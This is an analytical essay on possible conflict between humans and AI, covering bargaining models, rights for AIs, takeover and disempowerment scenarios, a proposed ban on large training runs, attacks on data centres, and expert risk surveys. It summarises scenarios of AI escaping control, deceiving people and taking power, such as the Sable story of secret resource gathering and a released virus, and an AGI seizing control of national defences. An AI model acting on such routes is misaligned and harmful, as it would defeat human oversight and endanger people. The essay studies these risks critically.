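Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights, so granting them to AIs would not require deciding whether AIs are conscious.

A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the winner would never face a court. But courts could enforce ordinary contracts. If an AI agreed to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, a court could order compensation if either side failed to deliver. Property rights would let the AI keep its earnings, and the right to sue would stop people from using threats of damage to dictate the terms.

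In the game, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, both have gained more than the 5,000 they could have won by a surprise attack, and they can go on trading. Salib and Goldstein leave out that people usually value a later reward less than an immediate one, and say that including this would in general only increase the number of trades required. That is too optimistic, because if each trade is worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 5,000. For partners who trade once a day, this is a fall of about 20% a year. Few investors are that impatient, but a side that saw a one-in-five chance each year of the other attacking would value future trade less by about that much. Larger or more frequent trades would make peace easier to sustain.

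Trust would still matter, because attacking remains the best reply to an attack. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side, a side should keep trading if it thinks the other is more than 17% likely to do the same. If trade is worth only 5,001, it needs to be more than 99.9% sure. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs legal rights would help, since it would publicly show them that people intended to trade.

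They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners and still went to war in 1914. All these cases also involve people on both sides, with similar needs and fairly similar abilities.

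### Whether the stronger side would honour the deal

A party strong enough to take whatever it wants has no need to obey a court. Salib and Goldstein accept that this would be true of an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade. With such an AI, they write, "We are dead either way." But they think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach that point, because trade can benefit even a party that is better at everything.

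Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Doing so would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires an accountant who takes twice as long but charges $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip for something more valuable. Such a trade makes sense only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. An AI short of energy would do better to take the power supply and let them starve.

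Rights could also help an AI become that strong, since it could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs could not improve themselves without human oversight, and they would have to report to regulators. They would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an attacking AI much more than it hurt people.

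These duties forbid some of what a power-seeking AI would most want to do, so it would have a strong reason to evade them. Salib and Goldstein answer that without rights such an AI would attack anyway, and at worst the rights would delay the war. They concede that a delayed war could be deadlier. Their answer also depends on the game they chose to model the conflict. If people could otherwise control the AI or live peacefully beside it, giving it money and legal protection might create the danger that the rights were meant to prevent.

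### When one side is far stronger

Economic models can still help us understand an AI too strong for courts or armies to restrain. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for people but needs the zinc they produce to make paperclips. Thompson weakens humanity's position in stages, asking at each one whether the AI would take everything.

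At first, people can punish an AI for stealing their zinc. If punishing theft harms them less than tolerating it, they will punish it, and the AI buys its zinc instead. Later, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move their production to a rival that steals less, so a patient AI takes only part of the zinc to keep them from leaving.

Thompson then considers an AI with no rivals. People can't escape it, but they will produce less if they lose everything, so the AI benefits from leaving them something. The economist Mancur Olson made the same argument about dictators who expect to rule for a long time. As an invented example, suppose the AI can either seize 100 units this year and only 10 in each later year, or tax 40 every year. Taxing is better for the AI if it values a unit next year more than two-thirds as much as a unit now. Some researchers want to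 make AI safer by having it care only about the near future, but in this situation such an AI would be more likely to seize what it can.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to steal. People protect themselves by producing only enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance. This is the least convincing step, because Thompson lets the AI steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, but an AI that could overpower everyone might also force them to work.

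Mohseni's model is less hopeful because the AI's need for people can shrink to nothing. Suppose an AI can produce 100 units with human help and 95 without it. It would give up at most 5% of the world's resources to keep that help. If people need 10% to live as well as they did before AI, they can't get it through trade. Once the AI can produce all 100 units alone, an AI that cares nothing for people has no reason to give up anything for their help. People could still threaten to damage what it owns, but the same amount of damage matters less to an AI that can produce more.

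The two models differ on whether the AI will always want something that people produce. Thompson assumes in all four cases that it will, and Mohseni does not. While the AI still needs people, the models largely agree. In Mohseni's, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power may pay people only enough to keep them working, much like Thompson's tax collector. Thompson also judges outcomes by whether people avoid total plunder, while Mohseni asks whether they are better off than before AI. Slaves whose patient master feeds and educates them would meet Thompson's standard but could easily fail Mohseni's.

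Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI and concludes that it would have little reason to steal. If it harmed people, for example by polluting, they might pay it to stop. But an AI that needs no workers may still want the land and energy that people use, and people could pay it only with something it wanted. Mohseni agrees that an AI that took nothing from people would leave them no worse off, but doubts that one with unlimited goals would take nothing.

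Mohseni's assumption seems more realistic for a mature superintelligence, since AI that is better than people at nearly everything could probably build robots to do their work. But Mohseni does not prove that this will happen, and building the robots would take time. Thompson's model may be a better guide to the years when AI is already very intelligent but people still run the mines, power stations and chip factories.

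After that, people would depend on the AI caring about them. Mohseni calculates how much it would have to care, on a scale from 0 (only its own goal counts) to 1 (only human welfare counts). If supporting people at their old standard of living sets back the AI's goal 9 times as much as it benefits them, the AI needs a score of at least 0.9. If it sets the goal back 99 times as much, the AI needs at least 0.99. An AI whose goal could be fully satisfied would need to care less.

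Competition could also favor AIs that don't care about people, because AIs that share their resources have less left to grow with. Suppose caring AIs leave people 10% of their resources, selfish AIs leave nothing, and monitors catch half of the selfish ones. The monitors would have to confiscate at least 20% of the resources of each AI they catch to keep selfish AIs from spreading.

### Defeat without a war

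Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, don't expect a superintelligence to bargain. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare humanity to a person playing chess against the best computer program. Anyone can predict that the program will win, even without knowing which moves it will make.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a fictional story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its company's control and secretly gathers money and computers. It releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. People turn to AI for treatments and give it more and more computing power, while robots take over the work of those who have died. Sable keeps the survivors alive only while it needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possible route to an AI takeover, and expect a real superintelligence to find a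 better one.

Such an event would still be a catastrophic conflict, because one side deliberately kills the other, but people would barely fight back, so it would hardly be a war. The story fits Mohseni's model well because the AI cooperates until it no longer depends on people.

The chess comparison supports only part of the argument. Chess players start with the same pieces, but an escaped AI would start with almost nothing in a world that people control. A strong chess program can lose to a good human player if it starts without its queen and rooks. The outcome would depend on how much the AI could acquire by stealing, hiring people or breaking into computers before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky and Soares are more convincing about an AI that has already gathered resources in secret than about one that people discover early.

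### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose control without any attack. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argued that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they have relied on human work and thought. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and films and newspapers need people to make them. If AI does these jobs more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

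Each change could speed up the others. A company that replaces its staff with AI can undercut competitors that don't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies instead of wages can more easily neglect its citizens, as some oil-rich states do. The companies can also use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour more automation. This could happen without any AI seeking power. Cade described something similar in 1966, when he predicted that rivalry would push governments into accepting "mechanical ministers".

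Mohseni cites horses and mules as a precedent for humans being displaced without a war. Most of the animals' US population disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Unlike horses, people can vote and own machines. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live on income from their property, as retirees do, if everyone accepted the same laws.

Mohseni replies that someone has to enforce those laws. Once people have no other source of power, the enforcer will be an AI or the few people who control it, and everyone else will depend on the enforcer's goodwill. Most people might reach that position early. If an AI can buy the same work from many groups, those groups will undercut one another until they gain nothing from the trade. Only those who control something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the most advanced chip factories, will be able to bargain.

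This process would have no obvious moment at which people should resist. Voters could reverse the early steps, for example by taxing AI companies and sharing the proceeds, but their power to do so would shrink as governments came to need them less. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI still depends on human labour, chips and power, as well as how capable it is.

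## Wars over whether to build superintelligence, and wars between machines

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis thought people who expect machines to take over were more likely to fight the builders than the machines themselves. In the Vice interview *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he rejected "the Terminator scenario" of humans against machines because he expected people to become alarmed and turn on each other before the machines got really smart.

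### De Garis's two camps

De Garis made an early version of the argument in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). He developed it in a 2005 book, *The Artilect War*, and summarised the book in a later paper of the same name. An artilect, or artificial intellect, is a machine with trillions of trillions of times human mental capacity. De Garis expects humanity to divide into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who want to stop them. A smaller group, the Cyborgs, would try to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and the Terrans would treat them as Cosmists.

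Neither camp could easily give way. For Cosmists, building artilects would be something like a religious duty, the next step in evolution. They would have the support of the artificial brain industry, by then the world's largest, and of the American and Chinese militaries, neither of which could let the other get ahead. Terrans would fear that artilects might come to see people as pests and wipe them out. They would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of lives, and they would have to act before the artilects existed, because afterwards they would lose. The Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves.

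This is the logic of preventive war, with the Terrans as the side growing weaker. De Garis expects political parties to form first, followed by assassinations of company heads and arson at robot factories. He thinks a world government will probably exist by the middle of the century. The Terrans would then seize it and start a purge, and the Cosmists would strike back.

His estimate of billions of deaths comes from a graph of the death tolls of three past wars: 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. The toll rose 50- to 100-fold between 1815 and 1945. Another rise of the same size over the following 130 years would bring it to between 2.5 and 10 billion in 2075, and the upper figure is more than the number of people now alive.

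Three hand-picked wars are far too few to support such a forecast. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed perhaps 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, and adding it to the graph would make the later growth look much slower. No war since 1945 has come near the trend. De Garis also cites 300 million political deaths in the twentieth century, but another of his essays, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, gives 200 million and reaches the same conclusion. A large nuclear war could kill billions, but that is true whatever its cause.

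When de Garis asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the danger, they usually split between 40/60 and 60/40. He thought such an even division would make the war more bitter. But he also noticed that most people, including himself, were torn, and people drawn to both sides seem unlikely to kill for either.

De Garis's camps also leave out people who would accept artilects later, or weaker ones now. No army backs the Terran side in 2026, because the US and Chinese governments have both refused to slow AI development. Such a war would need at least one powerful state willing to use force to stop the others.

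### Enforcing a ban

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down all the large computer clusters that train AI, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone, including armed forces, may use in training. The cap would fall over time as better algorithms made each chip more useful. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by air strike, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

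Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that the theorist was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than a likely nuclear war. The headline is close to the essay's ranking, which puts preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, though accepting some risk of a war is different from choosing one.

Whether a strike is worth the risk depends mostly on how dangerous the data centre is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike carries a 5% risk of a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity. The expected loss is 2.5% of humanity, so the strike saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone by default, so he could easily think it would, but someone who put the danger from that data centre at 1% could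 not, because a strike can't remove more risk than the data centre poses. The benefit would also be smaller if the strike only delayed the project.

Defenders of the proposal compare it to other treaties that states enforce. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of the essay called the proposal sensible and distinguished "treaties with teeth" from other extreme ideas. Another replied that Yudkowsky's proposal went considerably further, because it would allow attacks on countries that had never signed.

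The distinction between enforcement and war is sound for countries that have signed. A treaty can specify in advance what is forbidden, what inspectors may see and what will follow a violation, so a government can avoid attack by complying and knows that its rivals face the same limits. A country that never signed has made no such bargain and would have every reason to regard the bombing of its data centre as an act of war. If the United States and China both joined, they could put pressure on almost anyone else by withholding chips, long before they considered bombing. If either stayed out, an air strike on it would be a preventive attack on a nuclear power, even if the treaty defined it as enforcement.

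Bombing a data centre is not technically hard. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* cites a Reuters report that a Ukrainian drone strike on 8 October 2026 halted work at a Russian data centre that housed two AI supercomputers. But Ukraine and Russia were already at war, so the strike does not show how a country at peace would respond to such an attack.

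Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, suggests a less violent method in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants legal caps on computing power, and security features in AI chips to help enforce them. Only a handful of companies make such chips, so governments could act through the supply chain. This would reduce the need for force, though it would be less effective against a country that made its own chips.

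In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare a ban with three alternatives. They favour an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring that would let the world stop dangerous AI development if it decided to. A halt could follow and might last for decades. The alternatives are an American government project to build advanced AI first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which states slow each other down by threatening sabotage. The table gives Barnett and Scher's ratings of two of the risks.

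| Course | War | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low |
| US national project | High | High |
| Light regulation | Medium | High |
| Threat of sabotage | High | Medium |

These are judgements by two people who already favoured a halt. The low rating for war is reasonable if all the major powers have joined the halt, but much less so if they are trying to impose it on a country that refused. The off switch might be easier to agree on than a halt, because a government that wants superintelligence could still want the ability to stop, whereas De Garis's camps have no such shared interest.

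### Violence so far

Some of the attacks de Garis expected early in the conflict have happened. On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. Prosecutors allege that four days later 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Court documents quoted in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) say Moreno-Gama had written about "our impending extinction". He has pleaded not guilty.

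McCabe's *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026) examined both attacks for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. According to Exame's summary of the study, *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), both met its definition of terrorism. Neither killed anyone, and the study found no link between them and no coordinated campaign. It also counted more than 240 AI-equipped number-plate cameras that people had destroyed in the United States by early September.

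Threats are far more common than attacks. According to ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*, a CNN investigation found that American police had responded to threats connected with data centres more than 100 times in a year. These threats almost never led to violence. A note at an Amazon building site in Virginia, for example, warned of pipe bombs that did not exist. In September, Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reported that protesters had attacked a laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres.

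Most of this anger is about electricity bills, water and pollution, not superintelligence. Residents would object to a data centre even if it ran only ordinary software. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) includes a foiled plot to attack a White House event with explosive drones, but the connection is weak. One suspect had been in contact with a group whose many grievances included data centres' water use.

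Moreno-Gama's case started an argument about whether warnings of extinction cause violence. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told The Straits Times (*Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*) that such rhetoric radicalises vulnerable people. The protest group Stop AI said that Moreno-Gama had asked on its online forum whether he could discuss violence, and never came back after moderators told him it would get him banned. Another group, PauseAI, told OPB (*Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026) that he had posted about 34 messages on its forum in two years, none of them an explicit call to violence.

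Weiss-Blatt's concern is reasonable, because believing that everyone is about to die can make almost any act seem justified. But very few of the many people who have heard these warnings have attacked anyone.

McCabe's study suggests that the danger would grow if opponents of AI decided that peaceful methods could not work. Its example is the African National Congress, some of whose members turned to sabotage in 1961 after the South African government banned it. The movement against nuclear weapons and power, by contrast, stayed mostly peaceful. Opponents of data centres still have good reason to use politics, since they stopped or delayed $64 billion worth of projects in two years, according to The Week's *AI*. People who fear superintelligence have won much less, and a few of them may be more likely to lose patience.

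### Machines that can bind themselves

Good worried in 1962 that intelligent machines might come into conflict with each other, though he expected them to merge instead. Machines that worked for rival owners would have to settle their owners' disputes, for example over territory or computing power, but they might do so more easily than people do. States fight partly because they can't prove what they know or guarantee what they will do later. An AI might be able to show a rival the program that will make its decisions, and the rival could check how it would behave.

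The same ability could start a fight. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, who dispute a resource. Before they bargain, each can commit to a program that determines what it will demand and what it will do if they disagree. Bargaining starts once each knows which program the other has committed to. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. Otherwise, each does what its program prescribes, which may be to fight.

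Suppose the resource is worth 100, each side would win a fight half the time, and each loses 25 by fighting, whoever wins. Each can then expect 25 from a fight. Alice plans to commit to accepting no less than 50, and Bob to accepting no less than 70. If Alice hears of Bob's commitment before making her own, she does better to take the remaining 30 than to fight. If Bob hears of hers first, he does better to take 50. But if both commit before hearing from the other, their demands add up to 120 and they fight, although each would have preferred either of those splits.

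Committing first is therefore valuable, and the rush to do so causes the clash. DiGiovanni adds that Alice might deliberately stop listening so that Bob gains nothing by committing before she does, and Bob might do the same. The drivers in Schelling's game of chicken have the same problem if each throws away the steering wheel before seeing what the other has done.

Conditional commitments are one way to avoid this conflict. Instead of making a fixed demand, Alice's program could demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and half otherwise. The programs could also include a rule for renegotiating when their demands clash, but a good rule is hard to write. If Alice and Bob agreed to split the difference, she would get 40 and he would get 60, but Bob could raise his share to 70 by initially demanding 90. A rule that gave each of them 30 would leave much less reason to exaggerate.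 It would waste 40, but both would still do better than by fighting.

DiGiovanni's model assumes that every commitment is fully believable and that neither side has private information. Both assumptions are doubtful for military AI. A government that showed a rival its AI's program might reveal weaknesses the rival could attack, and the rival would still have to check that the same program was running on the real weapons. Nobody can yet reliably predict what a large AI model will do by reading the numbers inside it. An AI might avoid this problem by handing the decision to a much simpler program, but its rival would need to know that the AI could not take the decision back. DiGiovanni's model also leaves out reputation, which could make AIs more careful if they expected to deal with many others.

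Ben Zweibelson's scenario in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* illustrates what might happen without such assurances. An American AGI persuades the US government that it alone can protect the country from China's AGI, and takes control of all national defences in May 2030. Within 12 hours, the Chinese AGI judges an attack almost certain and launches a preventive war. The story is not evidence that such a war would happen, and it does not explain why two such capable machines did not try to bargain.

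### Whether every race ends in war or loss of control

Aguirre argues that a race to superintelligence makes large-scale risks to society nearly inevitable unless someone interrupts it. On this argument, a continued race leads either to war, because great powers will oppose a rival that is building something that could give it a decisive strategic advantage, or to humans losing control to AI.

Other endings are possible besides those two. Aguirre also warns that a few companies could use AI to take power from everyone else. A state might win the race, keep control of its AI and dominate rivals who gave in without fighting. Several states might reach superintelligence at about the same time and deter one another, as nuclear powers do. AI progress might level off before anyone had a machine that others would go to war over.

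Aguirre would rule out a lasting human victory or a stalemate between human governments, because he thinks people cannot control a superhuman general AI they cannot understand or predict. But unpredictability alone does not make control impossible, since the engineers who built Deep Blue could not predict its moves but knew its goal and could switch it off. A superintelligence might resist being switched off, so the argument also depends on the claim that its goals would be wrong. Even then, Aguirre accepts that an AI in charge might treat people well.

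His argument is stronger against a race that never ends. If states deter one another but still face a combined 2% risk of war or loss of control each year, the chance of either happening within a century is about 87%. If the yearly risk were 0.1%, that chance would be about 10%. A stalemate could therefore prevent both outcomes for a long time, but only if people used that time to make the yearly risk very small.

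## How likely each outcome is judged to be

No war over AI has ever happened, so nobody can calculate the chance of one from past cases. The available figures are people's judgements and counts of past wars. Most of them cover something broader than a war over AI, such as human extinction from any AI-related cause or a world war from any cause.

### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in autumn 2023, and most respondents answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

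| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The mean is higher than the median, or middle answer, because some researchers gave very large figures. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points for the first question and 29 for the third. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more. About two-thirds of those surveyed thought superhuman AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

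The first and third medians can't both be right. The third is higher, but losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and got the same two medians in 2022, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine, and so made it seem more likely.

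War does not appear in any of the questions. Under their wording, a permanent loss of control to machines would count even if it were peaceful, but a nuclear war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors stayed in charge.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. A fairly small shift in opinion could have doubled the median from 5%, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share of researchers who said 10% or more rose from close to half in 2023 to 51% in 2024.

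People who worry about AI may also be more willing to fill in such a survey. Only 15% of those invited took part in 2023, and 10% in 2024. But researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can affect the result. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the first question.

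Wording can matter even more. In another study, college graduates gave a median of 5% when researchers asked for the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage. When the researchers instead asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about 750,000 times lower. AI researchers' answers would probably not change that much, because they are more used to numbers and those who had thought more about the risk tended to give higher figures. Still, a survey median of 5% is weak evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

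### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies how well people predict, tried to get more careful answers. From June to October 2022 it brought together 169 people, including specialists in particular dangers and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. As Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains, participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. The institute published these medians in 2023:

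| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity within five years | 8% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.55% | 0.07% |

The specialists in each row study that row's danger. AI specialists gave AI a higher chance of killing a tenth of humanity than nuclear specialists gave nuclear weapons, while the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely to do so. The nuclear figures are more relevant to catastrophic conflict, since nuclear weapons would probably kill that many people only in a war. But the figures don't separate nuclear wars related to AI from other nuclear wars.

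Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. Excluding the lowest and highest 5% of answers, estimates of the chance of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the groups. One reason is that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but fairly ordinary ones for the next few years, so near-term events could not show which side was right. The worried participants also overestimated how worried the others were. In a later FRI project, people concerned about AI and sceptics spent eight weeks trying to find the source of their disagreement. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. The two groups understood each other's arguments but still disagreed, largely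 about how fast the world changes and how much evidence a forecast of unprecedented disaster requires.

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These short-term questions covered subjects such as renewable energy, bioweapons and AI test scores. The specialists and the superforecasters had done about equally well overall, so the record so far gives no reason to prefer the specialists' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

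### What it means that forecasters were too slow

On AI in particular, nearly everyone has underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

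The median researcher in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 made an even larger error, expecting AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The same researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10%. They also gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2098, although the two milestones seem nearly the same.

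Forecasters have since raised their expectations, though perhaps not enough. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

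The same panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Under FRI's demanding standard, AI must beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. If AI meets that standard, the median expert expects it to do so in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Experts also gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as the rise of humans did.

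A mistake about how fast AI is progressing changes forecasts of catastrophe much more for the near future than for the whole century. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone thinks AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrived. If they give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, the chance of a catastrophe around then is 2%. If they should have said 60%, the chance of a catastrophe is 6%. Over the whole century, raising the chance of AGI from 80% to 90% would increase the risk only from 8% to 9%.

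Faster progress could also raise the 10% itself, because governments would have less time to agree on limits and engineers would have less time to learn how to control the machines. This effect seems more important for war, since rapid shifts in power are the hardest to settle by bargaining.

But Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic growth and employment by now. Geoffrey Hinton expected change too soon when he predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes the two reasons he now gives for the error. He says that cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and that he had modelled the whole profession on one former student who only read scans. Townhall takes the episode as a reason to distrust calls for regulation. It better supports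 the narrower lesson that an expert on AI's capabilities may misjudge how people will use it, which matters here because a forecast of war depends on both the capabilities and their use.

### How often great powers fight

The likelihood of war can be estimated by counting past wars instead of imagining future ones. Steven Pinker and others have argued that war has been declining, and point out that the great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War. Two statistical studies dispute how strong this evidence is.

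In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that the long peace after 1945 could have occurred by chance, so it did not show that the underlying risk of war had fallen. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be convincing evidence of a lower risk. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that states had started fewer conflicts since the end of the Cold War, but he saw no sign that wars had become less likely to grow enormous once they started.

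There have been two world wars since 1815, or a little under one per century. If the yearly chance had stayed the same throughout, the chance of a world war in any decade would be roughly 9%, and the chance of avoiding one for the 81 years since 1945 would be about 46%. The long peace would therefore be unsurprising even if the risk had stayed constant, so it is hard to tell whether the risk has fallen.

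Two wars are a tiny sample, and the calculation assumes that the risk is the same in 2026 as it was in 1826. Nuclear weapons may have made leaders far more careful than they were in 1914, or may only have made the next war deadlier if leaders fail to prevent it. Base rates are most useful as a check on extreme claims. Someone who puts the chance of a world war in the next decade at 0.1% or 80% should be able to explain what has changed enough to move the risk so far from the historical rate.

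Experts on international affairs seem more pessimistic. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published a survey in early 2025 in which about 40% of 357 strategists and forecasters expected another world war within ten years. This is the share who said yes, which can be very different from a probability. If every participant had put the chance at 45%, all of them could have answered no. The survey came soon after an American election and during wars in Ukraine and Gaza, which may have made another large war easier to imagine.

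### Whether any figure isolates war caused by AI

None of the surveys above gives a separate estimate for a war caused by AI. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of a preventive war over AI to be low in absolute terms, and Rendall and colleagues consider the effects of AGI on international relations very hard to predict.

A study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk from AI. The experts gave their estimates anonymously in three rounds in late 2025, and could revise them after seeing how others had reasoned. They thought that 18 of the 24 risks were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports estimates of 21% for cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons and 16.6% for an AI arms race.

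These figures don't measure the likelihood of war, since the arms-race category includes companies that release unsafe products to keep up with competitors. The threshold for catastrophe is also quite low. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), more than a million deaths would count as a catastrophe, but so would more than $100 billion in financial losses. A swarm of AI agents that took over the internet, as Amodei feared, could pass that threshold without killing anyone. The researchers also warn against adding up the 24 figures, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

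The experts thought that if governments and companies took affordable precautions, only five of the risks would stay above 10%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the five, but the arms race was not.

In 2023, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, published a personal estimate of a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. AI takeover accounted for 11 percentage points. The other 9 covered deaths from other causes connected with building AI or with the upheaval soon afterwards, such as more destructive war and terrorism. The 9-point figure is closer to an estimate of war caused by AI than any of the survey results, but it includes causes other than war and excludes any war that most people would survive. Christiano warned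 that he would give different numbers on different days.

### Individual warnings and public concern

Christiano has since become more alarmed about the near future. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). That month the head of a safety research team at Anthropic publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reported. In December 2024 Hinton had put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%.

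These people know the technology extremely well, and the first two may know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't. But newspapers report such estimates because they are striking, so a list of famous people's estimates is a much worse sample than even a survey with a 10% response rate. The experts' knowledge also helps them more in judging whether a machine might escape control than in judging whether China and the United States would fight over it.

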